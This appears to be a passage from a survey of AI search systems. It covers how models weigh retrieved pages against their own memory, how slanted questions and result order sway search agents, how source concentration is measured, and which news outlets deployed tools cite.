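Sometimes the model should decline to answer rather than follow either the page or its own memory. Pham and Tran award 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the page's answer has a 45% chance of being right, the answer from the model's memory 35%, and some third answer 20%, the model should decline.

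The same scoring shows why fixed rules fail. If a system always repeats the page, its average score is the share of right pages minus the share of wrong ones, which is 0.8 if 90% of pages are right and −0.4 if 30% are. The average score for any fixed rule is a straight line when plotted against the share of right pages. A system that knows how reliable its pages are can switch to whichever rule scores best at that level of reliability.

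To test the argument, Pham and Tran built a benchmark in which the question stays the same and only the retrieved facts change. The facts are correct, incomplete, false, or a mix of true and false versions. They scored 13 existing methods as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5 as the underlying model, methods that followed the context, or left the choice between context and memory implicit, scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were correct and between −57 and −74 when they were false. Methods that relied on memory avoided most of those losses but did much worse when the retrieved facts were correct.

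One of the methods, AdaCAD, pushes a model harder towards the retrieved text the more that text changes its answer. However, the size of the change doesn't show whether the text or the model's original answer is wrong. When Llama was given false retrieved facts on questions it could answer unaided, it got 69.7% wrong with AdaCAD and 19.9% wrong without it.

Before answering, the model in Pham and Tran's own system reads the retrieved facts and writes notes from its own knowledge that confirm, contradict or add to them. The system then estimates how reliable each note is. The system beat the best alternative by up to 26 points when the researchers gave it the true share of correct contexts as its prior. It brought no gain on questions where the model had no relevant knowledge.

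Nobody knows how often retrieved pages on the open web are right. Developers could estimate this separately for medicine, politics or breaking news, using questions whose answers later became clear. Disputed questions are the hardest case because they have no known answers to check against. Where the dispute is over values, it makes no sense to ask how often the pages are right. Even so, developers whose system always follows its pages are assuming that those pages are nearly always right, and the argument makes them state this assumption when they would otherwise leave it hidden.

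### Slanted questions and agents that search

The user's wording can change the answer even if the pages stay the same. With no page to read, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 88.9% of the neutral health questions, 92.5% of those that assumed the right answer and 66.7% of those that assumed the wrong one. A typical slanted question began "My doctor told me that" and asked how the treatment worked. One helpful page largely removed the effect of a wrong assumption, bringing GPT-4.1 to 93.0% and GPT-5 to 98.7% on those questions.

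In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in nine open models that answered questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics from a fixed set of facts. A high average score didn't guarantee consistent answers when the researchers rephrased the question.

A search agent adds another risk, because a slanted question can lead it to write a slanted query, which may miss the helpful page. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with ten recent models that wrote their own queries. They created small collections of short documents about invented people and events, so the agents couldn't know the answers from training. For example, an agent might have to find out who wrote the *Tannerholt Meridian Tables*. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure".

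For each run, the researchers recorded whether the search returned any document that contradicted the guess, whether the agent opened one, and whether it answered correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the user supplied the wrong guess.

| Model | Correct answer | Search returned opposing evidence | Agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
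| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Fable 5 was excluded because too many of its responses were missing.

The two GPT models often failed to find the opposing evidence. Qwen usually found it but didn't open it. The last three models opened it nearly as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. These failures need different remedies, but someone who sees only the final answers can't distinguish them.

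The losses from poor searching may be smaller on the real web. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing Maren Corvane's name would favour documents that mentioned her. Wan and colleagues found that Google returned many of the same pages for "aspartame is safe" and "aspartame is harmful", so a commercial search engine may undo some of a query's slant. The agents may also have been deferring to the user, which is a different problem from poor searching.

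Asking agents to search for evidence against their leading answer had mixed results. Qwen opened opposing evidence 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, though it opened opposing evidence hardly any more often. MiniMax opened opposing evidence 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. So we can't conclude that an agent weighed both sides well just because its log includes pages from both.

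Xiao and Yu also tested the order of results. The first page of results always contained one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that was irrelevant. Swapping the correct document at the top with the wrong one made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt the wrong document's answer, by 7.6 to 66.0 percentage points. Opus 5 was vulnerable mainly because it often didn't read further. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs in which it opened the correct document, but did so in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the correct document.

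When the models instead received the full text of all the relevant documents at once, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. The two tasks weren't equally hard, though. In the published example, three documents support the right name and two the wrong one. A model given all five can count them, while an agent limited to three searches or page openings may see only one document for each name. The sensible response then is to report the conflict, which GLM-5 did in 89% of runs and Opus 5 in only 3%.

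Earlier searches can also keep an agent searching in the wrong direction. In another test, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten unproductive search steps. Qwen changed direction in only 23.5% of these runs, compared with 87% after an equally long record of unrelated searches. Most of the other models also changed direction less often after the unproductive searches, but the difference was much smaller.

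*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) studies the same problem in agents that write long research reports. What an agent reads early affects its later queries, the documents it keeps and when it stops. The evidence in a report can be one-sided overall even when every citation supports its sentence. The study therefore compares pairs of runs that differ only in their search decisions, and measures which side the documents favour.

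### Telling persuasion from placement

Suppose an agent reads eight pages, six of which report that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs, and concludes the same. It may have relied on the better studies, followed the majority, followed the top page, or given the answer it would have given without the pages. The answer would be the same in each case, but changing the pages would affect it differently.

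| Change to the pages | If it weighs the evidence | If it follows quantity or placement | If it keeps its earlier view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse their order | Same answer | Answer may change | Same answer |
| Add copies of one page | Same answer | Answer may change | Same answer |
| Replace them with equally strong pages on the other side | Answer changes | Answer changes | Same answer |
| Weaken the studies but keep the number and order of pages | Less confident, or a different answer | Same answer | Same answer |

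Researchers also need either a run without any pages, to find out what the model would have answered anyway, or invented facts that it can't have learned beforehand. They need to know how good the pages are, too. A model is right to reject a harmful health page, but researchers must also test it with a good page to find out whether it rejects every page that contradicts its answer.

These experiments cover the first three rows of the table fairly well. Xiao and Yu isolate order, the name-swap studies isolate repetition bias by adding copies, and MillStone replaces one side's arguments with the other's. Only the fourth row directly tests whether a model responds to the quality of evidence, and none of these studies fully carries out that test. Adding references to a passage makes it look more scholarly but doesn't change the finding or the method behind it. Pham and Tran change whether the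 retrieved facts are true, but leave no sign in the text of which version to believe.

A better test would give a model two papers on the minimum wage, in two versions that differ only in the methods. The paper that finds large job losses would compare neighbouring counties over ten years in one version and survey forty restaurant owners in the other. The length, conclusion, journal and position would stay the same, so a model that gave the same answer both times would not be weighing the evidence.

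## How source concentration is measured

Audits of live systems usually start by examining which outlets the systems cite and how unevenly citations are spread among them. Researchers have several measures of this concentration, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

Suppose a search agent answers a batch of questions about the minimum wage, and its answers contain 100 links to news outlets. A news agency gets 50 of the links, a national newspaper 20, a broadcaster and a business magazine 10 each, and two regional papers 5 each.

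### Top share, HHI and Gini

The simplest measure is the share of the most-cited source:

top-source share = citations of the most-cited outlet / all citations = 50 / 100 = 50%

One measure of source concentration is the share of links that go to the most-linked source. Researchers often extend it to the top ten or twenty sources. The measure is easy to understand, but it ignores how the remaining links are spread. If one source had 50 of 100 links, its share would be 50% whether one other source had the remaining 50 or fifty others had one each.

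The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes every outlet into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.315

An index of 0.315 also means that if someone picks one of the 100 links at random, puts it back and picks again, there is a 31.5% chance that both picks lead to the same outlet. Economists use the index for market shares and often write the shares as percentages, which turns 0.315 into 3,150.

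Dividing one by the HHI gives the effective number of sources:

effective number = 1 / 0.315 ≈ 3.2

The six outlets are therefore about as concentrated as three outlets with equal shares. Some researchers instead calculate an effective number from Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next item. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) does this for the topics that people read about. The entropy version comes to 4.2 in this example and isn't comparable with the 3.2, because it gives small outlets more weight.

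The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, compares the outlets with one another. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, a study of how AI search tools cite sources and mention brands, rank the sources from least to most cited and use this formula, where *n* is the number of sources:

Gini = 2 × (sum of rank × citations) / (*n* × total citations) − (*n* + 1) / *n*

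For the six outlets, the sum is 1×5 + 2×5 + 3×10 + 4×10 + 5×20 + 6×50 = 485, so the Gini is 970/600 − 7/6 = 0.45. The Gini is 0 when all the outlets have the same number of citations and near 1 when a tiny fraction of them have nearly all the citations.

### Why HHI and Gini can disagree

Now suppose the agent also cites ten small-town papers once each.

| Measure | Six outlets | Sixteen outlets |
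|---|---|---|
| Top-source share | 50% | 45% |
| HHI | 0.315 | 0.261 |
| Effective number of sources | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Gini | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The agent's sourcing is now slightly less concentrated as measured by the HHI, which is based on each outlet's share of citations. The change is small because only 10 of the 110 citations go to the new outlets. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality between the outlets' citation counts, has risen sharply because ten of the sixteen outlets now have one citation each while the agency has 50.

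The HHI measures how much readers depend on a few outlets. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the agent spreads citations among the outlets it uses, which probably matters more to a small publisher than to a reader. For disputed questions, the effective number of outlets is usually more useful than the Gini coefficient because a few token links to obscure papers barely change it.

The measures often rank systems the same way. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), for example, found Baidu's answers more concentrated by both the Gini coefficient and the top-source share. But the rankings differed in Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025). Google's models gave 31.9% of their news citations to their twenty most-cited outlets, while Perplexity's gave 28.5% to theirs. Perplexity nevertheless had the higher Gini coefficient, at 0.77 compared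 with Google's 0.69. Perplexity's models had cited 1,430 news outlets and Google's 881, and Yang attributes Perplexity's higher Gini to the many outlets it cited only once or twice.

A network can also have both a high Gini and a large effective number. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a Gini of 0.873 and an effective number of 27.6 for a network of 1,204 organisations that work on AI models.

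Even the HHI can change direction if researchers adjust it for the number of outlets. The lowest possible HHI is 1/*n*, which is smaller for a longer list. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of the traffic that search tools send to websites, corrects for this:

normalised HHI = (HHI − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

In the example, adding the ten papers to the list lowers the ordinary HHI but raises the normalised HHI from 0.18 to 0.21. An even split across sixteen outlets would be much less concentrated than one across six, and the agent's citations are now further from an even split. An audit needs to state which version of the HHI it reports.

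### Overlap between two lists

Two systems can have identical HHIs without citing a single outlet in common. To compare the outlets themselves, researchers use Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard = outlets on both lists / outlets on either list

The sixteen-outlet list contains all six of the original outlets, so the Jaccard overlap between the lists is 6/16, or 0.375. The score is low even though the agent has barely changed, because Jaccard ignores how often each outlet is cited. Of the 110 citations, 100 go to outlets on both lists.

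Low values are also easy to misread. An overlap of 0.35 between consecutive days means that 35% of the sources on the two days' combined list appear on both days. If both days' lists are equally long, 2 × 0.35 / 1.35, or about 52%, of one day's sources reappear the next day, and about 48% do not. Schulte and colleagues interpret the same overlap as meaning that about 65% of sources change from one day to the next.

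### One answer or all of them

Source concentration can be measured within each answer or across many answers, and the two measures can rank agents differently. If Agent A cites the same five outlets in every answer, and Agent B cites one outlet per answer but a different one each time, A cites five times as many outlets per answer. Over twenty answers, though, A has cited only five outlets and B has cited twenty. Someone with a single question gets a wider choice from A, but the public as a whole sees more outlets through B.

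In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect systems like A, which cite several outlets each time but keep returning to the same ones. They compared pairs of answers and calculated the chance that outlets picked at random from each answer match. If two answers cite four outlets each and have one in common, the chance is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. They averaged this chance over all pairs and divided one by the result. For these two answers this gives 16, although only seven outlets appeared, because the measure describes the size of the pool the outlets seem to come from.

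This method also gives every pair of answers equal weight, which a simple total of citations does not. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected citations from three AI search products' answers to mental health questions. In English, the typical answer from each product had 10 to 12 citations, but ChatGPT's average was 32 because a few of its answers had very many. The ten answers with the most citations were all about medication or treatment guidelines. In a pooled total, an answer with 100 citations counts ten times as much as one with ten, so a few questions about drugs can determine which sites look dominant.

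### Domains, owners and original reports

Most audits count web addresses, because a program can read them from the links. They differ in which addresses they count as one site. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats blog.example.com and example.com as different sites, while Nguyen and colleagues group addresses by registered domain, such as nih.gov. That domain covers both the advice pages of an American government institute and PubMed, an index of papers by thousands of research teams who often disagree.

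Measured concentration changes when citations are counted by owner. If one company owns the newspaper, the broadcaster and the magazine in the example, four owners have 50, 40, 5 and 5 citations. The HHI rises from 0.315 to 0.415 and the effective number falls to 2.4. The Gini falls slightly, to 0.43, because the second-largest owner is now nearly as big as the largest. A media merger can therefore count as a step towards equality under the Gini, which is another reason not to use it to measure dependence.

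Counting citations by domain or owner does not show whether the reports are independent. A source is independent if its report does not derive from another source already counted. Newspapers and portals such as Yahoo routinely reprint stories from news agencies, so one report can appear under many names. Suppose half of the newspaper's 20 links and all of the broadcaster's 10 lead to reprinted agency stories. If those links are credited to the agency, which wrote the stories, it has 70 citations, the HHI is 0.515 and the effective number is 1.9.

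Ownership doesn't always show whether sources are independent. Two newspapers with the same owner may each send a reporter, and two rivals may print the same agency story. For a disputed question, independence matters more than ownership because a second copy of a story adds no evidence, even though it swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

Tracing reports to their origin takes more work than counting domains. Text matching will identify a story that two sites printed word for word, but not two articles that paraphrase the same press release. Yang lists reuters.com and yahoo.com as separate sources, and Kerche and colleagues also count domains, so their figures can't show how many links lead back to the same report.

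### Outlets missing from the count

Researchers also have to decide which sites are news outlets. Yang checked 83,533 domains against a list compiled from several databases and identified 1,795 as news. A small paper that isn't on such a list is left out of the results. If the list lacked the ten small-town papers in the example, the Gini would drop from 0.69 back to 0.45. Kerche and colleagues had a language model classify each site from its landing page, which can catch unlisted papers but introduces other errors. The model's labels matched an existing classification for 89% of 250 test domains.

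A related problem arises when a report publishes figures only for the leading outlets. Suppose readers of an audit know only that the agency has 50% and the newspaper 20%. They could estimate the HHI in three ways:

- Ignore the missing 30%: 0.29
- Treat the missing 30% as one outlet: 0.38
- Rescale the two known shares to add up to 100%: 0.59

The true value is 0.315, so ignoring the small outlets has little effect on the result here, but rescaling nearly doubles it. This matters for calculations like those in Nielsen's *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, which used only the ten leading brands for each AI tool.

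Researchers may also include sources that nobody chose. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents selected papers from a fixed collection. Its Gini coefficient includes unselected papers as zeros. Adding ten uncited outlets to the original six would leave the HHI at 0.315 but raise the Gini from 0.45 to 0.79. Including zeros makes sense for a fixed collection, but on the open web nobody can list every outlet that an agent might have cited.

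### Concentrated compared with what?

An effective number of 3.2 means little without a baseline. An even spread of citations scores best under these formulas, but few people would want an agent to cite a national statistics office and an anonymous blog equally often.

Audience figures are a more realistic baseline. Nielsen compared the HHIs of four AI tools, based on 100 invented queries about British news, with 2017 data on how people in Britain reached online news. Sources were far more concentrated for the AI tools than for any of the older routes, including going directly to a news site. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. The older data came mostly from tracking real users, whose questions and habits may not match a researcher's list of queries.

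Kerche and colleagues put the same questions to search engines and to models, using the search engines as a baseline. The gap between the two can widen because the search engines' diversity changes, even if the models' diversity does not. For questions in English about a single country's news, all four models drew on fewer effective outlets than the search engines did. For questions in local languages, the results were mixed. Much of the difference between languages came from the search engines, which were more diverse in English, while the models' diversity hardly changed.

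The closest baseline for a model's citations is the set of pages its own searches returned. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) sent 651 questions to an OpenAI model through its API and found that all 22,315 pages the model cited had appeared in its search results. Comparing the concentration of sources in the search results with that in the citations would show whether the search engine or the model had narrowed the range.

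### Why one run is not enough

The same question can return different sources a few minutes later. Schulte and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode 32 consumer questions up to ten times each. The average Jaccard overlap between runs within 24 hours was 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the subject. It was 0.34 to 0.42 between consecutive days, so waiting a day added almost no variation. The overlap for individual questions ranged from below 0.2 to above 0.8, so an audit needs many questions as well as many runs.

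Schulte and colleagues recommend at least eight runs per question for studying sources. They chose this number by comparing smaller samples with their full set of ten runs, but any eight of those ten would match the full set fairly well. Jiang and colleagues ran each question 20 times, and about 45% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved with GPT-5.5 Instant appeared in only one run. Eight is therefore better read as a minimum. The average overlap between runs was 0.40 for sites and 0.29 for pages, so an audit of outlets probably needs fewer runs than an audit of individual articles.

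Sample size also biases the measures. An HHI calculated from ten citations can't fall below 0.1, even if the agent chooses evenly among a thousand outlets. More runs tend to add outlets cited only once, which can raise the Gini, as the ten small-town papers did. Two audits of the same system could report different concentrations just because one collected more answers, so a fair comparison needs similar numbers of answers and citations.

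Measuring source concentration requires a separate rule for answers without citations. ChatGPT cited at least one source in only 42% of the repeated runs that Schulte and colleagues collected. They reasonably excluded the other runs when comparing sources, so the resulting overlap describes only the ChatGPT answers that included citations.

### What users see and what developers get

Many researchers collect answers through a programming interface because it is convenient and lets them choose the exact model. People who use the app may see different answers, since the company can add its own instructions, search settings and display rules there.

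To measure the difference, Jiang and colleagues ran 80 questions between March and July 2026, 20 times each in the ChatGPT app and 20 times each through OpenAI's programming interface, and pooled the runs. The figures below are for GPT-5.5.

| | Exact pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the interface's citations that the app also cited | 23.3% | 40.5% |
| Share of the app's citations that the interface also cited | 13.0% | 23.9% |

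The interface's search results and five pages of Google results together included only 26.2% of the pages and 48.7% of the sites that the app cited. Some of the mismatch may arise because the study counts supporting pages attached to a reference as cited, even when the app doesn't display them separately.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the rest. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent shopping questions to each app and then, usually within a fifth of a second, to the matching programming interface. The average overlap in domains between app and interface was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. When Schulte and colleagues repeated questions within the same product, the overlap was 23% for ChatGPT and 51% for Gemini. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and models, but the gap is large, especially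 for Gemini.

The effect on measured concentration varies by company. Nguyen and colleagues ran their English mental health questions both ways.

| Product | Domains cited by the product | Domains cited through the interface | Top-ten share, product | Top-ten share, interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 641 | 21 | 52.0% | 97.4% |
| Google AI Overview | 468 | 457 | 43.4% | 41.2% |
| Perplexity | 221 | 174 | 50.2% | 46.1% |

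An audit through the API would have described Google and Perplexity fairly accurately but ChatGPT very inaccurately. One reason is that OpenAI's model searched the web in only about half of the requests across all languages. It was also a small model, and may not be the one that free users of the app get, which OpenAI doesn't disclose. But Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, used the API version of the app's default model and still found that the API and the app often relied on different sources. The app also listed extra sources in a side panel marked "More", which the API did not return.

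Researchers who want to describe what the public sees need to collect answers from the app. If that is too slow, they can collect a sample from the app and check whether the interface gives similar results for that product.

### Many outlets, one view

None of these measures accounts for the articles' content. If an answer cites sixteen outlets equally, and all of them repeat a minister's claim that a higher minimum wage will eliminate few jobs, the effective number of sources is 16. If it cites only one newspaper, which quotes the minister, a worried restaurant owner and two economists who disagree, the effective number is 1. The first case is quite likely when officials agree, because news outlets tend to limit the views they report to those held by officials, a practice called indexing. To find out how many views an answer draws on, someone has to read the articles and classify their positions.

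The measures also don't account for quality or relevance. Nguyen and colleagues found an answer about anxiety medication that cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The mayonnaise article made the sourcing more diverse by every measure of concentration except the Gini. Diversity also isn't the aim for some questions, such as what the minimum wage is today, which needs only a link to the government page that states it.

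## Which outlets deployed systems cite

News is a small part of what AI search systems cite. Yang analysed 366,087 citations from a website where people typed their own questions, read answers from two AI search models side by side and picked the better one. The data cover 24,069 conversations between March and May 2025 and 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. News outlets received 9% of the links and social media 10%. Most of the questions were not about politics. Other auditors usually write their own questions, so these figures are closer to everyday use, although people who visit a site for comparing AI models may not be typical users.

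### How much goes to a few outlets

OpenAI's models relied on a few outlets far more than Google's or Perplexity's models did. Reuters received 22.8% of news citations by OpenAI's models, the Associated Press 12.2% and the *Financial Times* 7.0%. The twenty most-cited outlets received 67.3%, more than twice the share for Google's or Perplexity's models. The most-cited outlet was the Indian site indiatimes.com for Google's models, with 4.3%, and the BBC for Perplexity's, with 3.2%.

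These shares don't show whether readers see fewer outlets than they would without AI. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared three models with Google News. On seven evenings in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, about half of which came from a list of controversial issues. Over the week, Google News returned articles from an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini. The difference between Gemini and Google News could be due to chance.

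Only GPT-4o mini also spread its links significantly less evenly than Google News, as measured by the Gini index. Claude cited fewer outlets but spread its links about as evenly as Google News did. The results hardly changed when the researchers told the models the reader's age, gender, wealth or political leaning.

For British news, a single outlet often dominated the citations. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and collected more than 2,500 links. The table combines figures from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) and Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026).

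| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Its share of news links | Answers that cited the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 27% | None |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 37% | None |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |

On average, the top outlet received four times as many links as the second. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4%, the broadcaster GB News in 3% and the *Sun* in 1%. IPPR calls the experiment small-scale. Another AI model wrote the queries, and Google produced an overview for only 61 of them, but gaps this wide would probably appear in a larger sample too.

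Nielsen's May 2026 comparison of AI tools with older routes to online news uses IPPR's figures. The BBC's 41% share of news links in AI Overviews alone adds 0.41² ≈ 0.168 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration, or about 1,680 on the 10,000-point scale. Nielsen puts the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,000, and notes that a French study by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch, using a somewhat different method, found results around that level. He adds that AI tools send publishers far fewer visitors than search engines and social media do, so the few outlets that benefit are sharing a small total.

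### Different tools, different outlets

Models from different companies concentrate their news citations on different outlets, so a person who switches from ChatGPT to Perplexity sees largely different news sources. Yang compared the models' news citations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models cite the same outlets in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58.

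Huang and colleagues found similar differences across the whole web. They took 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 subjects such as religion, sport and politics. They collected answers from GPT-4o mini with and without search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity's search with a Grok model, along with Google's ordinary results. They listed the 100 sites each system cited most. The table shows how many sites these lists share, calculated from their Jaccard overlaps.

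| Pair of systems | Jaccard overlap | Sites on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary Google results | 0.68 | about 81 |
| Perplexity and ordinary Google results | 0.38 | about 55 |
| GPT-4o mini and ordinary Google results | 0.25 | about 40 |
| GPT-4o mini and AI Overviews | 0.24 | about 39 |

Wikipedia was the most-cited site in every system. It appeared for 81% of queries in Google's ordinary results, 58% with Perplexity, 49% with GPT-4o mini and 28% with AI Overviews. The systems differed most in their use of forums and social media, which made up 13.4% of the sites in Google's ordinary results and 8.5% in AI Overviews, but only 0.1% for GPT-4o mini, which cited more encyclopedias and news agencies instead.

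The study provides little evidence about disputed questions because most of its queries have an answer that nobody contests, such as who wrote a song. Google collected the queries around 2018 from people looking for information. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, well behind those in use at the end of 2026. The results are good evidence that the choice of system changes which sources are cited, but the percentages may no longer hold.

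China's Baidu differs most from the other systems. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* submitted 500 everyday English questions and their Chinese translations to both search engines in June and July 2026. Baidu rarely produced an AI overview in English, so the comparison of sources covers only Baidu in Chinese and Google in both languages.

| Setting | Different sites cited | Share of the top site | Gini |
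|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Chinese | 443 | 27.1% | 0.895 |
| Google, Chinese | 2,843 | 6.6% | 0.500 |
| Google, English | 2,677 | 5.5% | 0.462 |

The sites Baidu's overviews cited most were Baidu's own, including its encyclopedia and its question-and-answer service. The study counts each of these services as a separate site, so counting by owner would make Baidu's citations look even more concentrated. Google's figures were similar in both languages, which suggests that the company matters more here than the language. However, the researchers collected all the data from Milan, and someone searching in Beijing might see different results.

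Baidu and Google together cited 3,183 sites for the Chinese questions but had only 103 in common. Their answers were still close in meaning, with a median similarity of 0.81 on a scale where 1 means the same. This suggests that very different sources can lead to similar answers on everyday questions. There is less reason to expect this on disputed questions, where the sources disagree.

A tool may also cite few outlets from the user's own country. Guardian Australia's *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* reports on a study of Microsoft's Copilot in which the researcher found few Australian sources, most of them large companies. The study used seven prompts with a global focus, which would tend to bring up foreign outlets, so it can't show how Copilot answers a question about Australian politics.

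### Political lean and reliability

Yang rated each news outlet's politics by who shared its links on Twitter, using accounts matched to American voter records. An outlet counted as left-leaning if its links came mostly from registered Democrats. By this measure, between 73% and 85% of each company's news citations went to centrist outlets.

| Company | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality |
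|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. Right-leaning outlets are nearly absent, but calling that a bias requires a baseline, such as the share of relevant and accurate articles that right-leaning outlets publish, which nobody has measured. Minici and colleagues used Google News as a baseline, with a different set of ratings. They found that GPT-4o mini and Claude cited outlets slightly to the right of Google News, while Gemini cited outlets slightly to its left. The differences were a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale. The two studies are compatible, because a model can cite far more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets and still be to the right of Google News. Both rate whole outlets, so neither can show which side an answer favoured.

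The reliability figures also depend on who does the rating. Using scores from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini cited more factual outlets than Google News and Claude cited slightly less factual ones. When they used Wikipedia editors' list of reliable sources, all three models did better than Google News. By most ratings, deployed systems seldom cite notoriously unreliable outlets, but the ratings don't support a fine ranking of the systems.

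Yang tested whether users prefer answers with better sources, which would give companies a commercial reason to improve their sourcing. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user chose a winner, neither the politics nor the quality of the news outlets made a detectable difference. Longer answers did better. Users may rarely look at the sources, or the test may have had little to detect, since around nine in ten news citations already went to highly rated outlets. Either way, a company that judges its search product by which answer users prefer will learn little about its sourcing.

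### Official sources and local papers

Questions about a particular town are a useful test of elite sourcing, because the council, the police and the local paper often publish accounts of the same events. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette, describes such a test from October. Searchable, a company that specialises in visibility in AI search, asked 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities, on subjects including crime, planning, housing and council decisions, and gathered 244,725 citations from five AI tools.

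ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news sources for 0.9%. Wales Online was the only local title among the twenty news sources that ChatGPT cited most on local questions, and it ranked 18th, behind Wikipedia and Facebook. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime.

Waugh also gives shares of 21.2% for local newspapers and 18.8% for national ones, without explaining how they fit with the 0.9%. Searchable has a commercial interest in publishers worrying about their visibility. There is also no comparison with an ordinary search engine, which might rank the council's website first too. Still, the gap between 81.3% and 0.9% is hard to explain by these problems alone, and it suggests that ChatGPT relies heavily on official websites for local matters.

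That is often the right choice. The council's website is the best source for the date of some roadworks or the text of a planning decision, which a newspaper would only repeat. But if residents are fighting the council over a new housing estate, the council is a party to the dispute. Its website will give its reasons for approving the estate and probably won't cover the residents' objections in much detail. A local reporter might quote both sides, although the newsroom studies suggest that officials would get most of the space.

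Other audits differ on how often systems cite official websites. In IPPR's study of British news queries, government websites supplied 23% of the sources and journalism 40%. Minici and colleagues found that Claude was more likely than Google News to link to the White House and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but also to the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch, which regularly criticise governments. In Huang and colleagues' study of general questions, government and institutional sites made up only 7% to 9% of sources in every system, including ordinary Google results. Systems therefore seem to cite official websites most when people ask about a service that a public body runs.

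Counting websites also misses officials quoted in news stories. A Reuters article that quotes only ministers counts as journalism in all of these audits.

### What answers take from the sources they cite

An answer can draw on a narrower range of sources than its list of links suggests. Huang and colleagues broke a sample of answers into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate what share of them each cited page supported. In AI Overviews, the share for pages from forums and social media was 22.1 percentage points lower than for the average page cited in the same answer. The share for Wikipedia pages was 5.4 points higher than average in AI Overviews and 9.6 points higher in Perplexity's answers. A reader who sees Reddit among the sources may assume that other people's experiences shaped the answer when they contributed very little.

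Part of this gap may come from the method. The researchers scored each page by its best-matching passage, which favours long pages because they have more passages to match. When they averaged over all the passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Forum pages are often short, so the scoring method may have exaggerated the gap for them. The gap also doesn't show that the answers should have used the forums more, since a forum post may simply repeat what a better page explains.

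Search also made GPT-4o mini's answers less tentative. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of its text without search and 1.5% with it, a drop of 40%. In AI Overviews the share was 1.0%, 60% lower than in GPT-4o mini without search, but the two models come from different companies, so search may explain only part of the difference. Perplexity with Grok used tentative words 2.2% of the time, only about 13% less than GPT-4o mini without search.

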